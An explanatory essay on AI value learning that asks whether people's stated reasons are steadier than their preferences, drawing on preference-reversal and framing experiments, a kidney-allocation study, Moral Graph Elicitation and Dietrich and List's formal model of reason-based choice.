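# Are stated reasons more stable than preferences?

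## What a value learner learns from, and four ways a target can be stable

People's preferences shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options and from one day to the next. Psychologists have documented such shifts since the late 1960s. They are a problem for anyone building a value learner, a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or words and then acts on the result. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that a value learner should learn from people's reasons as well as, or instead of, their preferences. The proposal rests partly on the factual claim that the reasons people state are more stable than the preferences those reasons support. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from experiments on people, many of which were not about AI.

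### One kidney, two patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. In one pair, patient A is obese, does not drink, and has no dependent children and no convictions for violent crime. Patient B has a normal weight, had one drink a day before diagnosis, and has three dependent children and two convictions for serious violence. The patients are identical in everything else (years of life gained, time on the waiting list, expected working hours, risk of rejection).

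Imagine a participant, Nora, who sees this pair on Monday and picks A, explaining that B has two violent crimes on record. On Friday she sees the same pair again and picks B, explaining that three children depend on B. Real participants in the study changed their response to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average. A value learner could infer from Nora's answers that crimes matter most to her, that children do, that she gives the two about equal weight, or that she was tired on one of the days.

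### From choices to a reward

The best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. People compare two outputs of an AI system, such as two answers to the same question, and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, which assigns a number to any output. They then hold the reward model fixed and train the system to produce outputs with high rewards. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 commonly links the comparisons to the rewards:

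ln [P(A) / P(B)] = r(A) − r(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, P(B) is the probability that she picks B, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, she is equally likely to pick either one. If A's reward is one point higher, she picks A about 73% of the time.

For the kidney pairs, r can be a weighted sum of the patient's features. Features on which the patients are equal cancel out, so the only ones that count in Nora's pair are children, crimes, drinking and obesity. Suppose her weights are +0.4 per child, −0.5 per crime, −0.2 per daily drink and −0.1 per step on the obesity scale, where obese is two steps above normal. Children put B ahead by 1.2 and B's lower obesity score adds 0.2, while crimes and drinking subtract 1.2. B leads by 0.2, which gives B a 55% chance of being chosen.

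With weights like these, a person could easily choose A on Monday and B on Friday without any change in values. Nora would also have given those two answers if she had cared most about crimes on Monday and had come to care most about children by Friday. Even with 60 choices per person per session, Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices do not reveal why an individual's preferences changed. They call for data about people's reasoning.

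In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family of methods related to the formula, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour. These methods usually assume that people choose better options with higher probability and otherwise err at random. The paper argues that people also depart from their best option in systematic ways, and that random error is a poor model of those departures.

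### Preferences and the several kinds of reason

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, as shown in a choice or rating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "thin" concept. The ranking may express a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgment about which option is better all things considered. Nora, for example, could feel warmer towards A and still judge that B ought to have the kidney. The ranking also doesn't show the person's reasons for it.

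A stated reason is a consideration that a person offers in words for a choice or judgment. A motivating reason is one that actually moved her, whether or not she states it. Philosophers also speak of normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference between normative and motivating reasons with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If she acts because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason, but it does not justify the tax. In public, she would probably give the reduction in child obesity as her reason.

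Stated reasons can also differ from motivating reasons because people are unaware of what moved them. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a vain person who picks a shop because it has a mirror, without realizing that this is why. Similarly, Nora cites B's convictions on Monday, but B's drinking may have moved her without her noticing that she minds it. Or perhaps A's place on the left of the screen made the difference, in which case her choice had a cause that was not a reason. Whether a criminal record should affect who gets a kidney is a separate question about normative reasons, and Nora could be wrong about it even if she is sincere and right about her own motives.

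A principle is a general reason meant to hold across many cases. When Nora says "B has two convictions", she commits herself to very little about the next pair. If she adds that violent offenders should always go to the back of the queue, she has stated a principle, and she breaks it on Friday.

### Preferences made on the spot

Random error is tolerable because it averages out over enough comparisons. The more serious worry is that people may have no settled preference for their answers to reflect. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time.

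In a classic experiment, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

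The mismatches ran almost entirely one way, so careless answering does not explain them. In 42.5% of all responses, people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the long shot, and in 3.1% they did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

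A framing effect is a change in response when the same facts are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked students about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble.

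The wordings are not quite equivalent, since "200 will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) traced part of the effect to such gaps. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) ran a replication with 1,697 people and still found an effect when both options were fully described.

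Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take findings like these to show that people compute preferences from reasons and values, and that a learner given only the resulting ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse. If so, Nora's remark about the three children is more useful to the learner than her pick of B, because it applies to every later pair in which the number of children differs. But in the betting experiments, some students' stated reasons also changed with the question. In interviews after a later round, they talked only about the odds when explaining their choices, and about the amount to win when explaining their prices.

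### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things, and a learner's target may be stable in one sense and not in another.

| Kind of stability | What it requires | A test with Nora's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Retest stability | The same response to the same question at a later time | Show her the identical card on Monday and Friday |
| Frame invariance | The same response to equivalent descriptions or orderings | Reshuffle the rows, or replace "5% risk of rejection" with "95% chance of no rejection" |
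| Resistance to pressure | The same response when only the audience or the majority view changes | Have her answer in front of colleagues who favour A |
| Generality | Success in predicting her judgments in cases nobody has asked her about | Use "more children first" to forecast her answers to new pairs |

One of the students who bet for real money showed perfect retest stability. Offered a near-certain small win and a long shot, he chose the near-certain win all three times but set a higher price on the long shot each time. In the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, he explained that he liked "to go with the sure thing". The experimenter then showed him that she could take points off him indefinitely by trading the two bets back and forth at his own prices. He conceded the point but still said he would be happier playing the near-certain win. Which bet he seemed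 to value more depended on whether she had asked for a choice or a price. Switching from a choice to a price is a bigger change than rewording a card, but the failure is much the same as a failure of frame invariance.

Nora's answers could also be unstable in other ways. Suppose that in private she picks B every time, however the card is laid out, but switches to A in front of colleagues who think violent offenders have forfeited their place. Her choice is then stable over time and across layouts, but not across audiences. Or suppose that nothing changes her choice on this pair and she always cites the children. Another pair in the kidney study sets a patient with two children against a patient with four children and, again, two convictions (the two differ in other respects as well). If Nora now picks the patient with two children, the reason she consistently gave was of little use for predicting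 this choice.

One also has to say what is supposed to be stable: the choice, the reason, or the pattern behind many choices. Keswani and colleagues measured the stability of choices by counting how often a participant gave her usual answer to a repeated pair. To measure the stability of the pattern, they fitted a statistical model to each session's 60 choices and checked how far one session's model agreed with the next, beyond chance, on thousands of random pairs. Participants who were steadier on one measure tended to be steadier on the other. But when the researchers split participants at the median on each measure, 55 of the 404 had relatively unsteady answers and a relatively steady model, and 49 had the reverse. The 55 resemble the version of Nora whose weights never change but who finds it hard to choose between the two patients.

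Stated reasons and choices can also change independently of each other. If Nora says on both days that the crimes count against B and the children count in B's favour, but chooses differently each day, only her verdict has changed. If she picks B on both days, first for the children and then for the healthier weight, her reason has changed but her verdict hasn't.

### Steady and inaccurate

A stated reason is accurate when it matches the reason that moved the person, and repeating it doesn't guarantee a match. Nora might sincerely cite the three children every week for a year when she is actually moved by A's obesity. A learner that believed her would be liable to predict her choice incorrectly once it encountered a pair in which the parent was the heavier patient. Without such a pair, it couldn't discover the mistake from her choices.

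The kidney study provides a little evidence on this. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them, and compared the scores with each feature's influence in the models of their choices. The match was worst among the people with the steadiest answers, probably because they relied on few features but reported using more. The evidence is weak because the result is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words. Still, it does not support the idea that people who choose more consistently also report more accurately what influenced them.

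How much the inaccuracy of stated reasons matters depends on the learner's purpose. If the learner is meant to predict Nora's next choice, a reason that did not move her is poor data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychological theories deny that reasons typically cause actions, but reply that reasons can still serve as justifications. A system needs those justifications if it is instead meant to act on grounds that people would defend.

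Some argue that a value learner should target reasons rather than preferences because reasons are more stable. Sceptics reply that people construct their reasons too, often after the choice and to fit it. Others object that stability alone is the wrong test, because a prejudice can persist through any number of retests, and people ought to change their minds when they learn something new.

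## The case that reasons are steadier than preferences

People who want AI systems to learn from reasons mostly write about "values", meaning the considerations people use to judge their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferences "constructed, not basic", and want ambitious AI systems to follow "the underlying values that generate those preferences". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) hope for systems that "distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) favor values because these are supposed to be "what we really care about", whereas preferences depend on how we currently understand the options.

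None of them lays the argument out in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People compute their preferences from reasons and values.
2. The computation varies with context, such as the wording of the question or the role the person is in.
3. The reasons and values that go into the computation vary less.
4. A value learner should aim at whatever varies less, provided people would also stand by it.
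5. So a value learner should aim at people's reasons and values.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about psychology, while premise 4 is a claim about what a learner ought to do. Framing effects and preference reversals are good evidence for premise 2 but not for premise 3, because preferences would also be unsteady if the reasons behind them were. Testing premise 3 requires collecting reasons from the same people more than once, as the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg did with moral dilemmas, or under more than one wording.

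### Evaluating first, weighing second

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people build their reasons out of evaluative concepts such as honesty, health and beauty. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. If you call a doctor's answer honest, you describe it and commend it, but if you call it preferable, you only commend it. Applying a thick concept can take a good deal of thought. To judge whether an act was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act got them closer to it. A learner therefore can't treat helpfulness like the number of children, as an item listed on a patient's card.

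They propose a three-stage model of decisions. The person first evaluates the options separately under each concept. She then "commensurates", or trades the evaluations off against each other to get an overall ranking, and finally acts on that ranking. The second stage can fail. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good.

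Context mainly affects the second stage. When Nora switched from patient A to patient B, her judgments about the children and the convictions may have stayed the same, while only the trade-off between them changed. If so, a learner that had recorded the two judgments would have had information about her that stayed accurate all week.

The judgments that held steady still don't settle who should get the kidney, because that depends on the trade-off, which is the part that moved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to make the trade-offs. For a general assistant, they turn to a standard outside the user's preferences, the ideal of a good assistant. In a formal model by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, the weighing stays fixed and the considerations that come to mind change.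 So even people sympathetic to premise 3 disagree about which part of the computation is stable.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues object to two common ways of telling an AI system what people value, rankings of options and plain text. A ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or under pressure from her family. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system instructed in plain text to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. People also write slogans like "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered view about safety or just loyalty to a side.

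Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" rather than taking people's stated reasons at face value. These models are structured representations that restrict what can count as a value and record how a value justifies a choice. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which constrains the form of a sentence but leaves its content open. The models should resist distortion by influences such as addiction and social pressure, represent values that people share, and carry over to new situations.

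Edelman and colleagues address stability most directly when they draw on the philosopher David Velleman, who suggests that values are patterns of goodness that people abstract from many standpoints and contexts. Honesty, for example, tends to be useful to different people at different times, while a local preference lacks that stability. But if a consideration has to hold up across contexts before it counts as a value, premise 3 is true partly by definition. The empirical question is then whether anyone can pick out, in one conversation today, the considerations that will last. Edelman and colleagues list "Still mostly theoretical" among the problems of their own approach. Their worked case study is the earlier experiment by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who all co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* too.

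### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but only the intimacy you want from the evening is a value. Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, goes as follows:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The others concern a ten-year-old who won't do his homework and the weapons of the January 6 rioters.
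2. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when she lived by it.
3. The interviewer collects the things she pays attention to when she chooses and drops the merely instrumental ones.
4. It puts the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which she edits until she is satisfied.
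5. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
6. Where a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second for that context. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

The researchers then rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. A card's score rises when people judge it wiser than another card, and rises more if that other card was itself judged wiser than many others.

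In the abortion case, some people began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they turned out to be paying attention to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Someone who disagrees with them about abortion could easily accept that consideration.

The researchers ran the procedure with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair place. People whose first message was more ideological felt just as well represented as the others. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which each card was supposedly wiser than the one before it.

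These results are encouraging about fairness and coherence, but they do not test premise 3. Klingefjord and colleagues report no second interview with the same person and no reworded version of a scenario, so we don't know whether a participant would have produced a similar card a week later.

In a closer test of generality, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and marked the ones it would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. These similar rates are weak evidence of transfer, because the software had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, and people may approve of a kindly worded card almost anywhere. Endorsing a card for a second scenario also doesn't show that the card predicts what the person would decide there.

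Another difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write the same story in the opposite direction. If majorities approved that one too, their agreement would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than their values.

Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that values are stable. They call values "highly contextual", which is why every arrow comes with a context, and they say that people's values change productively as they learn what matters to them. Participants reported having a clearer idea of what was important to them after the process. That could mean the interview uncovered values they already had, or that it helped create them.

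### Inferring values that nobody has shown

A learner might also want to know what supports a preference because it can then work out others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than they ever get to demonstrate. You have probably never run away from a scorpion in your bedroom, yet a stranger can be confident that you don't want one there, because it would threaten your health, which the stranger can safely assume you value. De Font-Reaulx argues that such inferences are possible because human values have a rational structure in which people value many things for their expected effect on more basic ones.

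The paper's example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A simplified version of the formula for an outcome o that affects one other outcome x is:

V(o) = r(o) + [expected value of x if o happens] − [expected value of x if o doesn't happen]

Here V(o) is the total value of o to the person, and r(o) is the value o has for her in itself. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and a sore arm makes the injection worth −3. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth −3 − 4 + 10 = 3, and she gets the vaccine. If she then reads that this year's vaccine only cuts the risk to 9%, being vaccinated is worth −3 − 9 + 10 = −2, and she doesn't get it.

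Her preference has reversed, but her attitude to the flu hasn't changed. A learner that had recorded only "likes being vaccinated" would now be wrong about her, while one that had recorded why she wanted the vaccine could have predicted the change. So the argument from reasons works well when preferences change because of new beliefs.

The example gives less support to premise 3 as a whole. De Font-Reaulx argues that unseen values can be inferred from known ones, which concerns generality, and offers no new data on whether the basic values last. Readers may also substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value" in the paper, so its contrast is between basic and derived preferences. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience to support the claim that the mind computes expected value on a common scale of subjective value. That would support premise 1, but a person may be unable to put the basic items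 of such a computation into words.

### Do reasons come down to preferences?

Some philosophers hold that all reasons are reasons for preferences. If so, a learner that looks for the reasons behind preferences might seem to find only more preferences.

Rowland (2022), in *Reasons as Reasons for Preferences*, argues that a reason to do something simply is a reason to prefer doing it. This would explain why, if Melbourne's better food is a reason for you to go there rather than to Canberra, it is also a reason for you to prefer going there. The same correlation seems to hold for beliefs and for attitudes such as admiration. Reasons for preferences can't be reduced to reasons for action, because we have reason to prefer that a world war not break out even when we can do nothing about it.

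But Rowland reduces reasons to reasons *for* preferences, so reasons still underlie preferences. The food in Melbourne, for example, still supports your preference for going there. Rowland also allows that being a reason for a preference may be a fundamental property that nothing else explains. The theory concerns normative reasons, so it has no bearing on how long people's motives last.

A stronger objection goes back to David Hume. He wrote that a man asked why he exercises will say he wants to stay healthy, and if asked why he wants that, will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason. If every chain of reasons ends in a desire like the desire to avoid pain, then reasons ultimately rest on a kind of preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a desire has to be about something. Someone who wants to be honest needs a concept of honesty, which a bare ranking doesn't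 contain. This shows that a learner needs more than a ranking, but it leaves open whether the desires at the end of a chain are any steadier than those at the start.

### More basic need not mean more stable

Even if people compute their preferences from their values, the values could be less steady than the preferences. In the weights used earlier for Nora, drinking and obesity cancel out, so B's lead over A is three times her weight per child minus twice her weight per crime. If her weight per crime stays at 0.5 while her weight per child varies between 0.5 and 0.9 from day to day, B's lead varies between 0.5 and 1.7. She therefore prefers B every day, even though her weight per child sometimes nearly doubles.

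Values also change permanently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can change their values deliberately, by practising an art to appreciate it better or by taking up a new way of life. People can also adapt to an oppressive situation without deciding to.

Defenders can answer by narrowing premise 3. They need reasons to be less sensitive than preferences to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. When reasons do change, a learner should often follow the change. Edelman and colleagues want models that can distinguish a reconsideration the person would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure, a distinction that would be pointless if values never changed.

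The narrower premise is easier to test by rewording a question and counting how often people change their choices and how often they change their reasons. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers gave different explanations when the question changed. They may have cared about both the odds and the winnings all along, with the question affecting only how much weight they gave each. A learner that relied on their explanations would still have recorded different reasons for their choices than for the prices they set.

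## A formal model in which preferences change and the weighing of reasons does not

Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) sets out a model in which a person's ranking of bundles of considerations stays fixed, but her preferences change because different considerations motivate her at different times.

Dietrich and List argue against a standard assumption in economics that a rational person's preferences over fully described outcomes never change. On that assumption, she can change her mind about an action only by learning more about its likely results, as Miriam did when she read that this year's flu vaccine barely worked. They describe another kind of change. A policy maker who is motivated only by cheap oil prefers invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy. He may know in the abstract that the invasion means war, but this knowledge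 may not motivate him until he grasps what a war is like. His preference can then reverse even though he expects the same consequences as before.

### Options, properties and weights

The model has four ingredients:

- X is the set of options, such as the patients who might get a kidney.
- P is the set of properties that could matter to the person, such as having children.
- M is the set of properties that motivate her in a particular state of mind. They can pull in opposite directions.
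- The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties against each other.

To compare two options, cross out every property that isn't in M and check which of the two remaining sets ranks higher. If M[x] stands for the properties in M that option x has, the rule is:

she weakly prefers x to y under M ⇔ M[x] ≥ M[y]

A person weakly prefers x to y if she likes x at least as much as y. Dietrich and List leave open how a property gets into M. The person might only need to be able to conceive of it, or she might have to understand it vividly, as with the war, or pay attention to it.

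Nora now considers a new pair of patients. Patient A would gain many years of life from the kidney (L). Patient B has children (D) and has waited a long time (W). Nora's weighing relation ranks {D} above {L} and {L} above {W}.

| Properties that motivate Nora (M) | A's properties in M | B's properties in M | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, W} | {L} | {W} | A |
| {L, D} | {L} | {D} | B |
| {L, D, W} | {L} | {D, W} | Not settled by the ranking so far |
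| None | None | None | Indifferent |

If Nora considers life-years and waiting time on Monday, she picks A. If she considers life-years and children on Friday, she picks B. Her preference has changed even though her weighing relation is the same. The third row stays open because the relation ranks whole sets, and the ranking so far doesn't include {D, W}. That set would probably beat {L}, since {D} does so alone, but Nora might think that a parent who has waited so long is by now too ill to benefit much.

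In a companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) call the weighing relation, not the preference order, the "underlying stable feature" of a person. This supports the case for learning from reasons less than it may seem to. Premise 3 of that case was that reasons vary less than preferences, but in the model preferences change because the motivating reasons do. If Nora reports her motives honestly, she will say "A has more years to gain" on Monday and "B has children" on Friday, so a learner's record of her reasons will be as changeable as her choices. The stable part is how she would rank the considerations if they were all in front of her, which she hasn't said.

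### Two axioms and a theorem

Dietrich and List derive the rule from two axioms about how a person's preferences in different states of mind fit together.

**Axiom 1.** If exactly the same motivating properties hold of two options, the person is indifferent between them.

**Axiom 2.** If more properties start to motivate her, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two stays the same.

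Axiom 1 implies that Nora doesn't care which of two patients gets the kidney if they differ only in ways that don't currently matter to her. Axiom 2 implies that if she starts to care whether a patient once donated an organ, her ranking of patients A and B stays the same as long as neither ever donated one.

The theorem also requires that if two sets of motivating properties are possible for a person, the set of properties common to both is possible too. Nora can be in the states {L, W} and {L, D}, so it must be possible for L alone to motivate her. Given this condition, and complete and transitive preferences in each state, by the theorem a person satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates her preferences in every state by the rule above.

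The proof compares two different pairs of patients, seen in two different states of mind, where each pair presents a choice between {D} and {L}. We reduce each state to the properties that both states share. None of the dropped properties holds of a patient in the relevant pair, so by Axiom 2 neither preference changes. The two parents now look the same to Nora, as do the two patients with years to gain, so by Axiom 1 she can swap one pair for the other. The two preferences must therefore agree, so we can write "{D} beats {L}" without specifying the pair or the state.

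With only two patients, the theorem puts little constraint on Nora's preferences. Three properties give eight possible sets M, and Axiom 1 requires indifference when M is empty. The other seven states each compare a different pair of sets, so some fixed weighing relation would fit any preferences Nora had in them. The flip in the table therefore gives no evidence that her weights are stable. The axioms constrain her further if we add a third patient, C, who has children but only a short wait. Comparing C with A means weighing {D} against {L} whether or not waiting time is in M, so Nora contradicts the model if her preference between A and C changes when waiting time starts to motivate her.

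Even then, it may be possible to explain the violation away. Dietrich and List discuss a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant until he starts thinking about whether dinner comes with wine, and then prefers the vegan place. Neither restaurant serves wine, so he seems to violate Axiom 2. They reply that a second property, sophisticated food, which the vegan restaurant does have, must have started to motivate him along with the wine. This is plausible, but an observer who is always allowed to add such a property after the fact will never find a violation. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2011), which presents a sister model with similar axioms, allows two readings of them. They can be testable claims about psychology, provided that we can tell what is salient to someone independently of her choices. Or they can be constraints on how we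 describe her, so that an apparent violation shows that we listed her considerations wrongly. We could discover that a person's weights are stable only on the first reading.

### From rankings to weights

The weighing relation need not be transitive, although the word "weighing" suggests that it is. Dietrich and List imagine three cars, each with exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer's preferences among the cars can be transitive in every state of mind while her weighing relation ranks {fast} above {big}, {big} above {environmentally friendly}, and {environmentally friendly} above {fast}. This can happen because every car has two of the properties, so she never has to rank all three single properties at once.

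A second theorem rules out such circles if two conditions hold. For any two possible sets of motivating properties, some possible set must contain both. And for every combination of properties that can occur together, some option must have those properties and no others in P. Patients A and B alone don't meet the second condition. Meeting it would require three more patients: one with children but neither of the other two properties, one with a long wait but neither of the other two, and one with none of the three.

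In an important special case, each property has a numerical weight, and the person adds up the weights of the properties in M. Weights of 3 for children, 2 for life-years and 1 for a long wait give both of Nora's choices in the table, and B now wins the open row by 4 to 2. The weighted sums used earlier for Nora's choices work the same way, except that they always count every feature.

Whether reasons add up also affects how much a learner can infer from a stated reason. Dietrich and List point out that a property counts for or against an option in every case only if its effect doesn't depend on which other properties are present. Philosophers called particularists or holists deny that reasons work this way. If they are right about Nora, "B has children" may favour B here, but a learner may be able to infer little from it about how she would judge a parent who differs from B in other respects.

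### When the context decides what matters

The 2013 model takes M as given. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) makes M depend on the context, which can include the options on offer, the wording, a default or the background music. M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the person in context K, and she picks the option whose properties in M(K) rank highest.

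They also widen the class of properties that can count. Besides properties of the option itself, such as being a large apple, it includes properties of the context alone, such as the presence of chocolate, and properties that relate the two, such as being the last apple in the basket. In one example, Weak-willed William wants a large piece of fruit but politely avoids taking the last of its kind. When the basket contains a chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the largest piece. The chocolate removes politeness from M but doesn't change his ranking of bundles, which places a small fruit he can politely take above a big one he can't.

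William's politeness and his weakness for chocolate both make his choices depend on context, but in different ways. As a polite guest he always avoids the last apple, so his motives are steady but refer to the situation, which Dietrich and List see as typical of sophisticated choice. They see his behavior as closer to bounded rationality when a smell changes which properties motivate him at all.

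Dietrich and List attribute framing effects to changes in M. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), the working paper behind their 2016 article, defines a framing effect as a reversal of choice that occurs because two contexts make different properties of the options salient. Suppose Nora's card for A and B is headed "Waiting list and prognosis" on Monday and "Family and prognosis" on Friday. If the first heading produces M = {L, W} and the second M = {L, D}, she picks A on Monday and B on Friday, which is a framing effect under this definition. They treat "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as two properties, although every food with one has the other, so that the definition also covers rewordings of a single fact.

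The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, finds this interesting but isn't entirely convinced. He argues that if we distinguish properties that finely, an outcome may no longer determine a list of properties, even when we know which ones count in the context. The definition also can't show that headings affect people by changing what is salient; that takes experiments.

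### Why choices and statements don't settle the weights

A learner that knew M on every occasion and saw enough choices could recover the weighing relation, but only for pairs of sets that come up for comparison in some state of mind. If A and B are the only options, children and waiting time both belong to B, so the learner can't tell from any choice whether {D} ranks above {W}.

The number of choices needed can also be large. The kidney study described patients by eight features. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 256 possible bundles and 32,640 pairs of bundles to rank. A learner can't infer much of that ranking from sixty choices a session unless it assumes that people add up weights, in which case it has only eight numbers to estimate.

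The bigger difficulty is that nobody observes M. Suppose a learner sees Nora pick A on Monday and B on Friday. Either M changed and her weights didn't, or life-years and children motivated her on both days and she ranked {L} above {D} on Monday but below it on Friday. Her choices fit both explanations, and so do her remarks about A's years and B's children. It would help if she had said on Monday, "I did think about B's children, but the extra years matter more." That would show that children were in M when she chose A, so the simple salience explanation would be wrong, and a learner would have reason to suspect that her weights changed. This evidence is missing when people mention only the consideration that decided their choice.

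Carefully designed choices can help identify a person's reasons, up to a point. Dietrich and List count a property as motivating when its presence or absence affects choice. They compare bundles that differ as little as possible, since a shopper who takes the larger of two T-shirts may have chosen it because it was blue. But sometimes no such comparison is available. In one of their examples, a voter picks experienced candidates in one election and young ones in another. If every experienced candidate is old and every young one inexperienced, we can't tell from his votes whether he cares about experience, age or both.

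Schwarz makes a similar point with two drinks. You prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice, though colour isn't one of your reasons. Schwarz notes that if we say M contains whatever properties are in fact the person's reasons, the model can't also explain what it is for something to be a reason.

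He adds that many of the reasons people cite don't belong in M. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you say that it's raining. But the outcome you value is staying dry, and the rain only explains why you need an umbrella for that. Likewise, if Nora says "B's body is unlikely to reject the kidney", she may be stating a belief about the operation and care about the years of life it would bring. A learner that had already entered life-years as one of her basic considerations would count the same concern twice if it also entered low risk of rejection.

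Dietrich and List suggest using verbal reports, along with neurophysiological data, to choose between models that fit the same behaviour. They hypothesize that people have better access to the properties they are focusing on than to the features of the context that made them focus there. If so, Nora could tell us on Friday that she was thinking about the children without realizing that the heading on the card had made her think of them. Dietrich and List also say that people may not have direct access to the weighing relation. If Nora doesn't, she may sincerely misreport her weights.

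A person may also be insincere about her reasons. Dietrich and List note that people under criticism often pretend that respectable reasons moved them. In the model, they do this by finding a set of acceptable reasons and an acceptable weighing relation that together yield the choice already made. A learner can't detect the pretense from that choice, because the stated reasons were picked to fit it.

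### Would enough context properties fit any behaviour?

Unless we restrict the list of properties, a fixed weighing relation can fit almost any pattern of choices. The axioms of the later model connect choices in two contexts only if those contexts have the same context properties. Suppose each occasion has a property of its own, such as being Monday's session, and no two patients have all the same properties. Then choices on different occasions cannot conflict, and even choices made by rolling dice would fit a fixed weighing relation.

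Even a short list leaves a choice between two kinds of model. Dietrich and List prove that for every model in which M varies with context, another model with a constant M predicts the same choices in the contexts it covers. The second model includes the context in the bundles. In Nora's case, M would contain L, D, W and F all week, where F is "the card has the family heading". {L} would rank above {D, W}, and {D, W, F} above {L, F}. She would still pick A on Monday and B on Friday, but because she gives the children more weight when the heading mentions family, not because different properties are salient to her. The relation is fixed in both models, but in this one only because it includes the effect of the heading, so learning it would not provide weights free of framing.

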